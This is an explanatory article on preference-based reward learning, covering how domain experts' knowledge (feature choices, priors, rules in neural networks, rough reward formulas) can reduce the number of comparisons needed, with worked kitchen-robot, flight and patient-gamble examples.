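# Using Domain Expertise to Speed Up Learning a Reward Function from Preferences

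## How is a reward function learned from a person's choices, and where can expertise help?

Preference-based reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system estimates what a person wants by showing them two behaviours at a time and asking which is better. The estimate is a reward function, a rule that gives each behaviour a number, higher for behaviour the person wants more. The system can then search for behaviour that scores well. Researchers have applied the method to robot arms, simulated cars and video games. It belongs to a broader family of methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has played a decisive part in training large language models (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

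Comparisons became popular because the alternatives are hard. An engineer can write the reward function by hand, but Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) describe that work as notoriously slow and prone to error. A person can demonstrate the behaviour, but only if they can control the robot, which may be an arm with seven joints. A person can also score the behaviour, but this is harder than choosing the better of two options. In Stanford ILIAD's *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), the researchers doubt that anyone could rate a robot's grasp from 0 to 10 with much precision.

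However, a choice conveys very little information. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that an answer to a two-way comparison carries at most one bit, the amount in a fair coin toss. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) attribute the inefficiency to using two-valued answers to learn a continuous function with many dimensions.

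Domain expertise, meaning knowledge of the task rather than of machine learning, is one way to make up the shortfall. A cook, a nurse or a driving instructor knows a lot about the task before answering the first question, and can supply assumptions in advance, a rough formula, a demonstration, reasons for choices (rationales) or written scoring criteria (rubrics). All of these affect the same small piece of mathematics.

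### Carrying a knife across a kitchen

Some of the experiments in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) take place in a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm carries a utensil over a worktop, past a stove, a person and an overhead rack. The kitchen also contains a sponge, a banana, a soup can and a sugar box. Our example is a smaller version of that kitchen, in which the arm carries a knife.

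One trip across the kitchen is a trajectory, ξ, which is a sequence of states and actions. Whether a trip is good depends on measurable quantities called features. Suppose there are six: the distance from the stove, the distance from the person, how far the blade points away from the person, and the distances from the sponge, the banana and the soup can. The system measures each feature at every step and adds up that feature's measurements, giving the trajectory six totals, Φ₁(ξ) to Φ₆(ξ).

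The standard assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of these totals:

R(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + w₆Φ₆(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ)

Each weight w expresses how much a feature counts and in which direction. A weight of +1 on the distance from the stove means that trips further from the stove are better, −1 means that closer trips are better, and 0 means that the distance doesn't matter. The system has the features from the start, so learning the reward function means finding the weights.

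Modelling the reward as a weighted sum of features is a strong assumption. A weighted sum cannot express "keep at least half a metre away; beyond that, distance does not matter" unless somebody builds a feature for it. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible family of curves, and reports that this was necessary for tasks where a linear reward would require several extra features.

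They objected that a weighted sum of hand-made features is not expressive enough. The linear form is still used because it keeps the calculations small and a person can read the result.

### From a choice to a probability

People do not always choose the option that is better by their own lights. They misjudge distances, lose concentration or find the two options nearly equal. The Bradley-Terry model, which Kaufmann and colleagues call the prevalent approach, allows for this by making the choice a matter of probability:

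P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(A) − R(B)]))

The larger an option's lead in reward, the more likely the person is to choose it. The reliability parameter β sets how closely the person's answers follow their true reward. At β = 0 every answer is a coin toss, and as β grows the answers approach perfect consistency. With β at 1, the probability of choosing an option is 50% if its lead is zero, 73% if its lead is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3. The Elo system in chess uses the same relation to predict how often the stronger player wins from the gap in rating points.

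Doubling every weight has the same effect on the formula as doubling β, so the answers alone can't show whether a person has strong preferences or answers carefully. The overall size of the weights also doesn't affect which option is better. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) therefore restricts the weight vector to a length of at most 1. It measures success by alignment, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weights, which equals 1 when the two point in the same direction.

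The answers then change the probabilities of the candidate weights through Bayes' rule:

P(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × P(w)

Here P(w) is the prior, the probability of each candidate before the answer, and P(w | answer) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the system rescales the products to add up to 1.

Suppose there are only two candidate reward functions, one that counts only distance from the stove and one that counts only distance from the person. Trip A leads by 2 on distance from the stove, and trip B leads by 2 on distance from the person. Under the model, the person has an 88% chance of picking A if the stove candidate is correct and a 12% chance if the other is. Starting from even odds, a choice of A raises the probability of the stove candidate to 88%. A second choice of A on an equally clear pair raises it to 98%. If the second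 choice is B instead, the two candidates return to even odds.

### Why the learning is slow

Adding features multiplies the number of candidate reward functions. If each of the six weights can be −1, 0 or +1, there are 3⁶ = 729 candidates. A yes/no answer can at best halve the number that remain, and nine halvings can separate only 512 candidates, so the system needs at least ten error-free answers. It may need more, because real comparisons rarely split the candidates exactly in half.

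If an expert says that the sponge, the banana and the soup can are irrelevant, their three weights become 0. That leaves 27 candidates, which five answers can be enough to separate. If the expert adds that the other three features can never count against a behaviour, each remaining weight is 0 or +1. That leaves eight candidates, which three answers can separate.

Errors raise all these figures. An answer that is right 90% of the time carries about 0.53 bits instead of 1, because the system must allow for the chance that the answer is wrong. Dividing the total information required by 0.53 gives a rough minimum for the average number of answers needed.

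| What the expert has supplied | Candidates | Information required | Error-free answers, at least | Answers that are right 90% of the time, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 729 | 9.5 bits | 10 | 18 |
| Three features are irrelevant | 27 | 4.8 bits | 5 | 9 |
| The other three never count against a behaviour | 8 | 3 bits | 3 | 6 |

The remark about the sponge, the banana and the soup can takes a few seconds to make and, if it is true, gives about 4.8 bits of information, nearly as much as five perfect comparisons. Expertise can help by supplying information this quickly.

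Practical problems are larger than this one because weights can take any value. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers, instead of hand-made features to learn the reward for their most complex tasks. They collected 700 human comparisons for each of eight simulated robotics tasks. Contractors with no special knowledge read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of clips that were each one to two seconds long. They took three to five seconds per comparison on average. At that pace, 700 comparisons take between 35 and 58 minutes.

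Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work they built on, which had used hand-coded features. Their tasks were also much harder, so the ratio does not measure how many comparisons the features saved. Their experiments show that collecting many choices is practical when each takes four seconds and almost anyone can answer, but this may not hold when a specialist must read two treatment plans before each choice.

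They also assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time, which is not part of the plain Bradley-Terry formula. The person then chooses the option with the higher reward at most 95% of the time, however large the difference, so even the easiest question yields at most about 0.71 bits of information.

### Choosing which question to ask

Answers are scarce, so the system should not waste them. Learning what someone wants by asking them questions is called preference elicitation. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, treated it as a problem of weighing the user's effort against the quality of the eventual decision. Many of a person's preferences don't affect the decision at hand, so the system doesn't need to ask about them.

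For robots, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, had the system construct its own comparisons. Their rule, volume removal, looks for the pair of trajectories that will eliminate the most probability from the set of candidates whichever way the person answers. In symbols, it maximises

min { E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] }

where E is the average over the current candidates. In a driving simulation the method reached the desired reward function faster than methods that did not choose or construct their questions, and a user study followed.

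*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that the theoretically best question under this rule is one from which the system learns nothing. The two averages always add up to 1, so the smaller can never exceed one half. A pair of identical trajectories reaches that maximum, because every candidate then gives each answer a probability of one half. Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search tends to stop at other, more useful pairs before it finds this one. Even then, the person may find the two options hard to tell apart. For example, a robot choosing a speed between 0 and 10 metres per second would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

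Their replacement is information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the reward from asking a question. With H for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits, the gain from a question Q has two equivalent forms:

Gain(Q) = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)] = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

The form on the left defines the score as the current uncertainty about the weights minus the uncertainty expected after the person answers. The form on the right explains why the questions become easier. It is the system's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the system knew the person's weights, which is the person's own hesitation. Two identical trips score 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A pair on which half the candidates firmly predict A and the other half firmly predict B scores close to 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The stove-or-person question above, which is answered with 88% reliability,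 scores 0.47 bits.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks, with 100 randomly drawn sets of true weights, and found that information gain led to faster learning on all four. The simulated users followed the same kind of choice model that information gain relies on, which favours that rule, so the trial with people is better evidence. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a ball-tossing robot, and twelve about a physical robot arm. Each answered 15 questions from each rule in mixed order, without knowing which rule had produced each one. They rated the information-gain questions easier on every task. For the car and the ball-tosser, participants also saw the resulting behaviour and preferred what had been learned through information gain. The groups were small, and the experimenters had chosen the features.

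Before the questions began, participants ranked plain-language descriptions of the features so that they would answer consistently. This ranking itself gives information about the weights that would take many comparisons to recover.

The same framework provides a stopping rule. Each question has a cost c(Q), such as the time it takes to answer, and the system keeps asking only while some available question has a gain at least as large as its cost. When a busy specialist is answering, c(Q) is large, so the questioning ends sooner and what the system knew at the start matters more.

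Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, object that information gain values precision about every weight, although many different weights lead to the same behaviour. They instead choose questions that distinguish between reward functions only when the difference has an effect, for instance when the functions rank behaviours differently. They report better results than with information gain in a synthetic task, an assistive-robot task and a language task.

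Planning one question at a time can also stop a system from asking any. Boutilier warned that this can happen when the system values a question by whether its answer would change the decision, but only a series of answers could change it. Information gain avoids this problem because it counts any reduction in uncertainty. Bıyık and colleagues prove that asking the most informative question each time gains nearly as much information as the best possible sequence, given a somewhat larger number of questions. But Ellis and colleagues object that some of this information is useless.

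Selecting questions carefully does not always help. Christiano and colleagues chose clips on which several copies of their reward model disagreed, and found that this made results worse in some tasks. Kaufmann and colleagues report that random questions have sometimes done about as well as selected ones, and they consider how to choose a selection rule for a given task an open problem. Selection can also be slow. In tests by Stanford's ILIAD laboratory, constructing one question at a time took between 79 and 189 seconds per question on five simulated tasks. The laboratory cut this to between four and six seconds by generating questions in batches of ten, but then needed more questions.

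### Where an expert's knowledge can enter

Expertise can inform four parts of the formulas: the set of candidate rewards, the prior, the model of how the person answers, and the choice of question.

The set of candidates depends on which features someone chooses. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) explains that most methods use hand-coded features that stay fixed throughout, and that good ones are difficult to design. If no feature measures which way the blade points, the robot can't learn to point it away from people, however many answers it gets. An expert can name the missing feature. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a way to do this without programming, called a feature trace. A person demonstrates a movement during which the feature steadily rises or falls, and the system learns to measure the feature from that demonstration. Experts can also narrow the set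 of candidates, as with the sponge, the banana and the soup can. A rubric does both, since it lists features and often attaches points to them.

Once a candidate is removed, its probability stays at zero whatever the person answers. A milder way to use the same knowledge is to put it in the prior. Suppose the expert is only fairly sure about the three objects, and the system gives each of their weights a 90% chance of being 0 and a 5% chance each of being −1 or +1. All 729 candidates remain possible, but the uncertainty falls from 9.5 bits to about 6.5. That is about 1.7 bits more than outright exclusion would leave, but later answers can still correct the expert.

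Expertise can first enter the model of answers through β. Someone who answers correctly 99% of the time supplies about 0.92 bits of information per answer, while someone who is right 60% of the time supplies about 0.03. One answer from the more accurate person therefore carries as much information as roughly thirty from the other, provided that the system knows who is answering. The model can also account for which features the person considered. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β, which is 0 if the person ignored that feature when choosing. A rationale goes further because it gives the system a second piece of evidence along with the choice.

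An expert can also direct the system's questions to what remains in doubt. This happens partly automatically, because information gain depends on the current probabilities. Once every candidate gives the soup can a weight of 0, comparing two trips that differ only in their distance from it has an information gain of exactly zero, and the system will not select that pair while a more informative one is available. An expert's statement therefore reduces the number of answers needed both by removing candidates and by influencing later questions, although a false statement influences those questions too.

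### What kind of knowledge the expert has

Experts can put only some of what they know into words. A cook can say that the knife should stay away from people. The same cook may be unable to say how many centimetres of extra distance from the stove would justify passing closer to a person, yet still choose between two trips without hesitation. Knowledge that the cook can state is best used to set the candidates and the prior, where a single sentence can provide several bits of information. The rest has to be learned from the cook's answers, each of which provides at most one bit.

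A written reward function and an expert's judgement can also be checked against each other. Muslimani and colleagues use the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to compare the preferences implied by a reward function with those of a domain expert. They tested it as an aid for reinforcement-learning practitioners who were tuning reward weights by hand for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. A low score would show that the function and the expert disagree, but not which is wrong. People's actions are not always reliable evidence of what they want either. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves.

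Knowing how a task works is also different from knowing what the user wants. A plastic handle softens near a hot stove no matter who the user is, but whether keeping the knife farther from the stove is worth ten extra seconds depends on who is waiting for it. Boutilier made the general point that actions can have the same effects for everyone even when users' preferences vary widely. In medicine, one of the applications he mentions, a doctor may know far better than the patient what a treatment will do, but that knowledge does not determine how the patient would trade pain against time.

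Calling the soup can irrelevant, which cut 729 candidates to 27, is a claim about what other people want, but it relies on the fact that a knife passing a soup can harms nothing. How well such claims hold from one person to the next is an empirical question. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues describe the right behaviour for a household robot as often highly personal, but *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* cites a driving study whose participants ended up with similar reward functions. Both can be true if people tend to agree on the sign of a weight, such as whether being further from other cars is better, but differ on its size. In that case, an expert could safely fix many of the signs for everyone but would have to leave the sizes to be learned from each person's answers.

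## Can general assumptions about what people want be built in before the first question?

If people agree on the sign of a weight and differ only on its size, a system can assume the sign before asking any questions. Most air passengers prefer the cheaper of two otherwise identical flights, and most patients prefer a longer life to a shorter one. These assumptions are weak because they don't specify how much money an hour is worth or how much risk a patient would accept for an extra year. They are also false for some people, so their value depends partly on whether the system can still learn that a particular person is an exception.

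### Hard constraints and soft assumptions

An assumption is a hard constraint if it rules out candidate reward functions, and a soft one if it only lowers their prior probability. A person's answers can overturn a soft assumption, but the lower that probability is, the more answers this takes.

The expert called the soup can irrelevant, with a 90% chance that its weight is 0 and a 5% chance that it is +1. But the cook wants the knife kept away from the can. The system shows the cook two trips that differ only in their distance from the can, by 2. If the weight is 0, the cook is equally likely to pick either trip. If it is +1, the cook picks the more distant trip 88% of the time. Each such pick therefore multiplies the odds of +1 against 0 by 0.88/0.5, or about 1.76. The odds start at 1 to 18, so after five such picks in a row the two weights are almost equally likely, and after a sixth, +1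 is more likely than 0.

If the system had instead given 0 a 99.8% probability and +1 a 0.1% probability, the cook would have needed thirteen picks in a row. If it had ruled out +1, no number of picks would have been enough.

Decision analysts have traditionally built in general assumptions as hard constraints. The most common is preferential independence, which means that a person's preferences about some attributes do not depend on the levels of the others. A passenger who dislikes layovers on short journeys but welcomes them on long ones breaks this assumption. If there are at least three attributes and the assumption holds for every subset of them, the analyst can write the person's values as a sum with one term per attribute and only has to find the trade-offs between them. The resulting model is inaccurate if the assumption is false. In *Modeling User Preferences via Theory Refinement*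 (2001), Geisler, Ha and Haddawy wanted assumptions that would "guide but not constrain" the questioning.

### From rules to a neural network

Haddawy, Ha and colleagues (2003) wrote the assumptions as rules, built a neural network that already followed those rules, and then trained it on the person's choices. The technique, called KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural network), already existed for classification problems such as recognising particular kinds of DNA sequence. Their paper, *Preference Elicitation via Theory Refinement*, brought together two applications of it to preferences, one to flights and one to medical gambles.

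For flights, the method works as follows:

1. The designers write the assumptions as if-then rules. One rule is that if flight 1 costs less than flight 2, takes no longer and has no more layovers, the person prefers flight 1. Two similar rules cover flights that are strictly shorter and flights that avoid a layover.
2. They give the network six inputs, which are the cost, duration and layovers of each flight, and a layer of units that compare them. A "less than" unit, for example, responds strongly when flight 1 is cheaper.
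3. They add a unit for each rule, which responds strongly only when all the rule's conditions hold, and connect these units to a single output, "flight 1 preferred".
4. They make the connections that express the rules strong. Every other connection also exists, but starts with a small random strength.
5. They train the network on pairs of flights for which the person's preference is known. Training adjusts all the connections, including those that came from the rules.

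The fifth step allows training to change the assumptions. If a passenger keeps choosing flights with layovers, training weakens the connections behind the layover rule. Training can also refine a rule. Geisler and colleagues give the example of a user who cares about cost only when two fares differ by some minimum amount, which the network can learn by adjusting its comparison units.

The rules apply only when one flight is at least as good as the other on every attribute. Suppose that cost and duration vary independently and that half of all flights have a layover. The rules then determine the preferred flight in three pairs out of eight. A system that followed them and guessed at random for the rest would predict about 69% of choices correctly before asking any questions. The person's answers are still necessary for the other five pairs in eight, such as those where one flight is cheaper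 and the other is shorter.

Geisler and colleagues tested the method on simulated passengers, using three sets of trade-offs between cost, time and layovers. With 30 example choices, the network with built-in rules reached about 84% accuracy. A plain network, which started from random connections, needed between 50 and 75 examples to do as well. The rules thus cut the number of examples needed by 40% to 60%. However, all three simulated passengers followed the rules perfectly, so the results show the reduction only for cases where the assumptions are true.

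Sorting flights also reduces the work of giving examples. A person who sorts flights into "like" and "dislike" implicitly prefers every flight in the first pile to every flight in the second, so two piles of seven yield 49 pairs. In a simulation of one passenger, the network with rules reached 89% accuracy from 14 sorted flights, while the plain network reached 72%. The network with rules reached about 94% from 49 pairs drawn at random, but those pairs involved 96 flights.

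### When a person breaks the rules

To find out how wrong the assumptions could be before they stopped helping, Geisler and colleagues measured how much a person's preferences violated them. They defined the distance between two reward functions as the probability that the two disagree about which of two randomly chosen flights is better. A person's degree of violation is the distance from their preferences to the nearest reward function that satisfies the assumptions. There are infinitely many such functions, so the researchers estimated the distance by sampling about 2,000 of them.

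This definition also gives the maximum accuracy possible under a hard constraint. If the violation is 0.19, even the best rule-abiding function predicts 19% of pairs wrongly, so a system limited to rule-abiding functions can't exceed 81% accuracy, however many answers it collects. The table compares this maximum with the soft version's accuracy, as reported in the longer account of the experiment.

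| Violation of the rules | Ceiling under a hard constraint | Network with rules, 30 examples | Network with rules, 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 81% | 85% | 92% |
| 0.36 | 64% | 76% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 50% | About the same as the plain network | About the same as the plain network |

When people violated the rules by up to 0.19, accuracy was essentially the same as for people who obeyed them. It fell at 0.36, and at 0.5, roughly the maximum, the rules no longer gave any advantage. Judging by these figures, the network learned much that the rules could not have expressed, and a false assumption did little harm because at worst the network performed like one that had started with no assumptions.

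Geisler and colleagues describe their results as encouraging but preliminary, and the way they created violations gives reasons for caution. They took preferences that obeyed the rules and shuffled the ranks of some flights at random. A network can't infer random ranks from cost and duration, so the plain network should have become less accurate too, but its accuracy stayed almost constant. The preferences may have been easier to learn than their violation scores indicate, possibly because sampling can miss the nearest rule-abiding function. That would make the estimated violation too high and the ceilings in the table too low. Real exceptions are also rarely random. Someone who enjoys layovers has a consistent taste, and the experiment did not include anyone like that.

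### Twenty-seven patients and their gambles

The medical application in *Eliciting Utilities by Refining Theories of Monotonicity and Risk* (Restificar, Haddawy and colleagues, 2002) used real people's answers from a psychology experiment that Miyamoto and Eraker published in 1988. The subjects were 27 hospital inpatients in Ann Arbor, Michigan, aged 20 to 50, with illnesses such as cancer, heart disease, diabetes and arthritis.

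Each patient answered 24 standard gamble questions. Each question described a state of health and offered a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, such as living 20 more years or dying at once. The patient then stated how many certain years in that state of health would be worth as much as the gamble. A patient who answered "eight years" would choose the gamble over seven certain years, but would choose nine certain years over the gamble. Restificar and colleagues could therefore turn each answer into training examples by picking 50 random points above the stated number and 50 below it. An answer in years is also more informative than a choice between two options, carrying up to about 4.4 bits if the patient can name any whole number from 0 to 20.

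The experiment compared three networks. One was a plain network with random starting connections. Another started with rules based on the assumption that more years of life are better. Under these rules, a patient prefers the gamble if both its outcomes are at least as long as the certain option and at least one is longer. The patient prefers the certain option if neither outcome of the gamble is longer and at least one is shorter. The connections for these rules started at a strength of 4, and all others started near 0.

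The remaining network also had rules about the patient's attitude to risk. These rely on a ratio called the proportional match:

proportional match = (certain years − worse outcome) / (better outcome − worse outcome)

A patient who values an even chance of 20 years or none at eight certain years has a proportional match of 8/20, or 0.4. This patient is risk-averse, because the gamble's average outcome is ten years, a proportion of 0.5. A patient with a proportional match above 0.5 is risk-prone. If a patient's proportional match is stable, the network can use it to predict answers to other gambles. For an even chance of 4 or 24 years, a match of 0.4 gives 4 + 0.4 × 20 = 12 certain years. The rules use a range of matches instead of a single value. They predict that the patient will take the gamble if the certain years offered fall below the range, and the certain years if they fall above it.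 They make no prediction within the range.

Restificar and colleagues held back between 1 and 23 of each patient's answers, trained the networks on the rest and measured how well they predicted the held-back answers. The network with the "more years are better" rules was more accurate than the plain one in 22 of 23 comparisons at the 90% confidence level. Its lead grew as the training data shrank, and was significant at the 95% level when the networks had seven or fewer answers to learn from. An assumption should help most when there are few answers, because a network with many can learn from them that patients want to live longer.

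The 22 results are not independent, because every comparison used the same 27 patients and largely the same answers. The plain network also had a simpler structure, with no built-in units for comparing two numbers of years, so some of the advantage may have come from those units rather than from the assumption about longer life.

The network with risk rules had the highest accuracy of the three, but Restificar and colleagues evaluated it only on risk-prone patients and the other two on all patients. They selected these risk-prone patients because their proportional matches were high on average and varied little. Patients who answer consistently are easier for any network to predict, so the higher accuracy does not establish that the risk rules helped. A fair test would run all three networks on the same patients.

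All 27 patients had answered all 24 questions years earlier, so the saving in questions is inferred from how well a network could have predicted the rest of their answers. Restificar and colleagues propose that interview software could stop asking questions once its network predicts a patient's next few answers well, and resume if the predictions get worse.

### Assumptions about which moments matter

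The rules for flights and gambles concern what people want. A system can also make assumptions about the form of a reward function, which is useful when the behaviour is a long sequence of movements. If a cook prefers one trip with the knife to another, the system cannot tell from that choice which moment decided it, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. It may have been the second when the blade passed someone's arm. Many reward functions that credit different moments would fit the same choice, so the system needs many comparisons to tell them apart.

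Verma and Metcalf (2022), in *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, address it with a framework called PRIOR. The usual way to train a neural reward function is to minimise a loss, a number that grows when the function disagrees with the person's choices. PRIOR adds further terms:

total loss = disagreement with the choices + λ₁ × departure from assumption 1 + λ₂ × departure from assumption 2

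Each λ sets how much weight an assumption gets. Departing from an assumption lowers a reward function's score, but that function can still score highest if it explains the choices well enough. The penalty thus has the same effect as a low prior probability.

One assumption is that states which help predict where a trajectory ends should get a larger share of the reward. To estimate these shares, Verma and Metcalf train a second network to predict the final state from the earlier ones and measure how much it relies on each. The other assumption is that the reward should depend on the states that best explain the person's choice. To find these states, they train a network to predict the choice from both trajectories together and measure how strongly each state influences the prediction.

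The system computes both assumptions from trajectories and choices, so the only expertise the person contributes is the vocabulary for describing states. In the main test, the task was to cross an 8-by-8 grid from one corner to the opposite one, and the vocabulary was eight yes-or-no statements, such as "at the top edge". PRIOR recovered a suitable reward function from 40 comparisons, whereas PEBBLE, the method it builds on, needed 96. The claim that PRIOR halves the feedback comes from this result.

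This evidence is limited. A program supplied the preferences and never made a mistake. One of the eight statements, "at the bottom right corner", described the goal, so the vocabulary contained a strong hint. When Verma and Metcalf forced both PRIOR and PEBBLE to produce only negative rewards, as the true function did, both found the best route, so much of PEBBLE's difficulty had been with the sign of the rewards. PRIOR still matched the true rewards more closely. The vocabulary helped somewhat, since a version of PRIOR that worked from raw observations also reached the goal but recovered the reward less well.

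Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, dropped the vocabulary and tested a simpler version on simulated robots. A network called a world model learns from the robot's own experience to predict what happens next, which requires no human effort. The system then adds up its current reward estimates for a trajectory and divides the total among the steps in proportion to how heavily the world model relied on each. If the total is 10 and the model relied on four steps for 10%, 10%, 60% and 20% of its prediction, the target rewards are 1, 1, 6 and 2. The added loss term is the mean squared difference between the estimated rewards and these targets. The assumption affects only how a trajectory's total is divided, and choices still determine which trajectory should have the larger total.

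On some robot-arm tasks, this version reached a success rate of at least 80% with as little as half the feedback other methods needed. Verma and Metcalf report that it recovered 20% more reward on average across the arm tasks and 15% more across a set of movement tasks such as walking. Those percentages match a comparison with the average of four competing methods. Judging by the average scores, its lead over the best competitor was about 18% on the arm tasks and 7% on the movement tasks.

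When the researchers divided the reward equally among the steps, the method did about as well as PEBBLE, so the improvement depended on knowing which steps mattered. When they weighted the assumption so heavily that the choices had almost no influence, the robot learned nothing. The method also tolerated errors, doing better on a window-opening task with 20% of the labels wrong than PEBBLE did with none wrong.

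However, all the labels came from hand-coded reward functions, and Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that states that matter for a world model's predictions may not matter to a person. In the kitchen, the moment when the arm turns under the rack may best predict the rest of the trip, but the cook cares about when the blade points at a child. An expert could know better than the world model which states matter here, but the method gives the expert no way to specify them.

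### Turning an expert's judgement into a prior

In the networks above, researchers decided how strongly an assumption should count by choosing a starting strength of 4 or a value for λ. Statisticians have long asked the expert instead, a practice they call prior elicitation. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) traces it back to the 1960s. Typically, an analyst who understands probability interviews a subject expert and converts the answers into a probability distribution.

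The usual approach is to ask an expert for a few summaries and fit a curve to them. Suppose the question is how many extra seconds a cook would accept to keep the knife ten centimetres further from the stove. The expert estimates that a quarter of cooks would accept less than 3 seconds, half less than 4, and a quarter more than 8. A lognormal curve, a common choice for positive quantities, cannot match all three numbers. The closest fit by least squares on a logarithmic scale puts them at about 2.8, 4.6 and 7.5. Two numbers would have been enough to fix the curve, but the mismatch would not have shown, and the compromise between all three may represent her knowledge better than any two alone.

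The alternative is to treat the expert's statements as noisy evidence, just as the system treats a user's choices:

P(w | statements) ∝ P(statements | w) × P(w)

The analyst starts with a vague prior, specifies how the expert would probably respond if a given set of weights were correct, and applies Bayes' rule. The result serves as the prior for the first question to the user. Because the system handles the expert's statements and the user's answers with the same kind of formula, it can allow for errors in both. It can also choose the most informative question to ask the expert, as it does for the user.

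Either approach can fail if the expert doesn't understand the question. "What is the weight on distance from the stove?" means nothing to a cook. Mikkola and colleagues distinguish questions about a model's parameters from questions about observable outcomes. For a reward function, the analyst can show the expert two trips that are identical except that one stays 2 units farther from the stove, and ask how likely a typical cook is to choose the farther one. If she says 73%, the Bradley-Terry formula with β at 1 implies that its reward is higher by 1, so the weight is 0.5. If she considers anything from 62% to 82% plausible, her answers specify a prior with the weight between about 0.24 and 0.76.

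Some statements translate more directly into a prior. Mikkola and colleagues describe a method by Daee and colleagues in which experts judge whether each variable in a statistical model is relevant. The prior for each variable combines a probability that its coefficient is exactly zero with a spread of possible values if it is not. A statement that the soup can is irrelevant could likewise be treated as probable rather than certain.

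Eliciting a prior takes the expert's time and isn't always worth it. The review repeats an older rule of thumb that elicitation is worthwhile when the expert knows a lot and data are scarce, as is typical of preference learning from a busy specialist. Often the right order of magnitude is enough, and improving the prior for one important parameter can change the result considerably.

However, people are poor at stating probabilities. They will give a number when asked, but may have given it little thought, and they find very small probabilities especially hard to judge. For a cook who cares about the soup can, correcting the system takes six picks if the expert put the chance of being wrong at 10%, and thirteen if the expert put it at 0.2%. How much a wrong prior slows learning therefore depends partly on how confidently the expert stated it.

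Setting a prior for several weights at once is harder still. An expert may believe that cooks who worry about the stove also worry about people nearby, and separate priors for the two weights would miss that connection. One standard way to describe such connections requires d(d + 1)/2 numbers for d parameters, or 21 for the kitchen's six features. Mikkola and colleagues conclude that most methods for several parameters are difficult to use beyond textbook examples. They found few experiments comparing elicitation methods, and no software that fits easily into statisticians' everyday tools.

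More recently, Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2024), in *Preferential Normalizing Flows*, asked the expert only to compare or rank alternatives by plausibility, not to give probabilities. A flexible neural network then inferred the whole distribution, including how the parameters are related. They tested the method on simulated experts, one of which was a large language model. Using comparisons to build a prior makes sense if one expert's prior then serves many users, since each user can answer fewer questions.

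An expert who can write down a rough formula for the whole reward doesn't have to describe the weights one at a time. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) combines a reward based on prior knowledge, such as this formula, with a correction learned from human feedback.

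## Can an expert's rough formula or demonstration serve as the starting point?

A cook might sum up the knife task as "distance from the stove, plus twice the distance from the person". This formula ignores the direction of the blade, and the 2 is a guess, but starting from it could still spare the cook many questions if later choices can correct it. The cook could also steer the arm across the kitchen once and let the system infer which weights would explain that trip.

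### Adding a correction to a formula

In *Residual Reward Models*, Chenyang Cao and colleagues define the reward for each step as

r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + c(s, a, r₀(s, a))

where s is the state, a is the action, r₀ is the starting reward, here the expert's formula, and c is the correction, which a neural network calculates. The starting reward stays fixed, and only the correction learns from comparisons. The network takes the value of r₀ as an input, so it can learn a rule such as "the higher the starting reward, the more to subtract".

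This is another way of setting a prior. Suppose the true reward follows a bell curve centred on the formula, so that small departures are likely and large ones are not. The most probable reward function is then the one that minimises

disagreement with the choices + λ × (size of the correction)²

which makes the formula a soft assumption. In practice Cao and colleagues replace the penalty with a limit. They pass the network's output through a function called tanh, which keeps the correction between −1 and 1.

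On the robot-arm tasks, the training works as follows:

1. The robot acts, and the system records each step with its starting reward and its total reward.
2. After every 5,000 steps, a teacher compares 50 pairs of clips, each 50 steps long.
3. The system adjusts the correction until the total rewards predict the teacher's choices well under the Bradley-Terry model.
4. It recalculates the reward of every recorded step.
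5. The robot uses the new rewards to improve its behaviour, and the cycle repeats.

The formula guides the robot before the correction has learned much, so even early clips show attempts at the task. Cao and colleagues argue that people can judge these clips more easily than clips of aimless movement.

### Where the starting reward comes from

The simplest way to get a starting formula is to have a person write one. For most of the arm tasks, the researchers wrote a formula that penalised the distance from the hand to the object and from the object to its goal. For two walking tasks, their formula only penalised leaning over, so the correction had to supply all of the reward for moving forward.

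A language model can also write the formula. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes the general technique. A developer gives the model a description of the goal and information about the environment, the model returns a reward function as code, and the robot learns directly from that code. Cao and colleagues instead treat the code as a first guess. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a short description of each task and the simulator's source code, but not the simulator's own reward. They generated five candidates and kept the best one without revising it.

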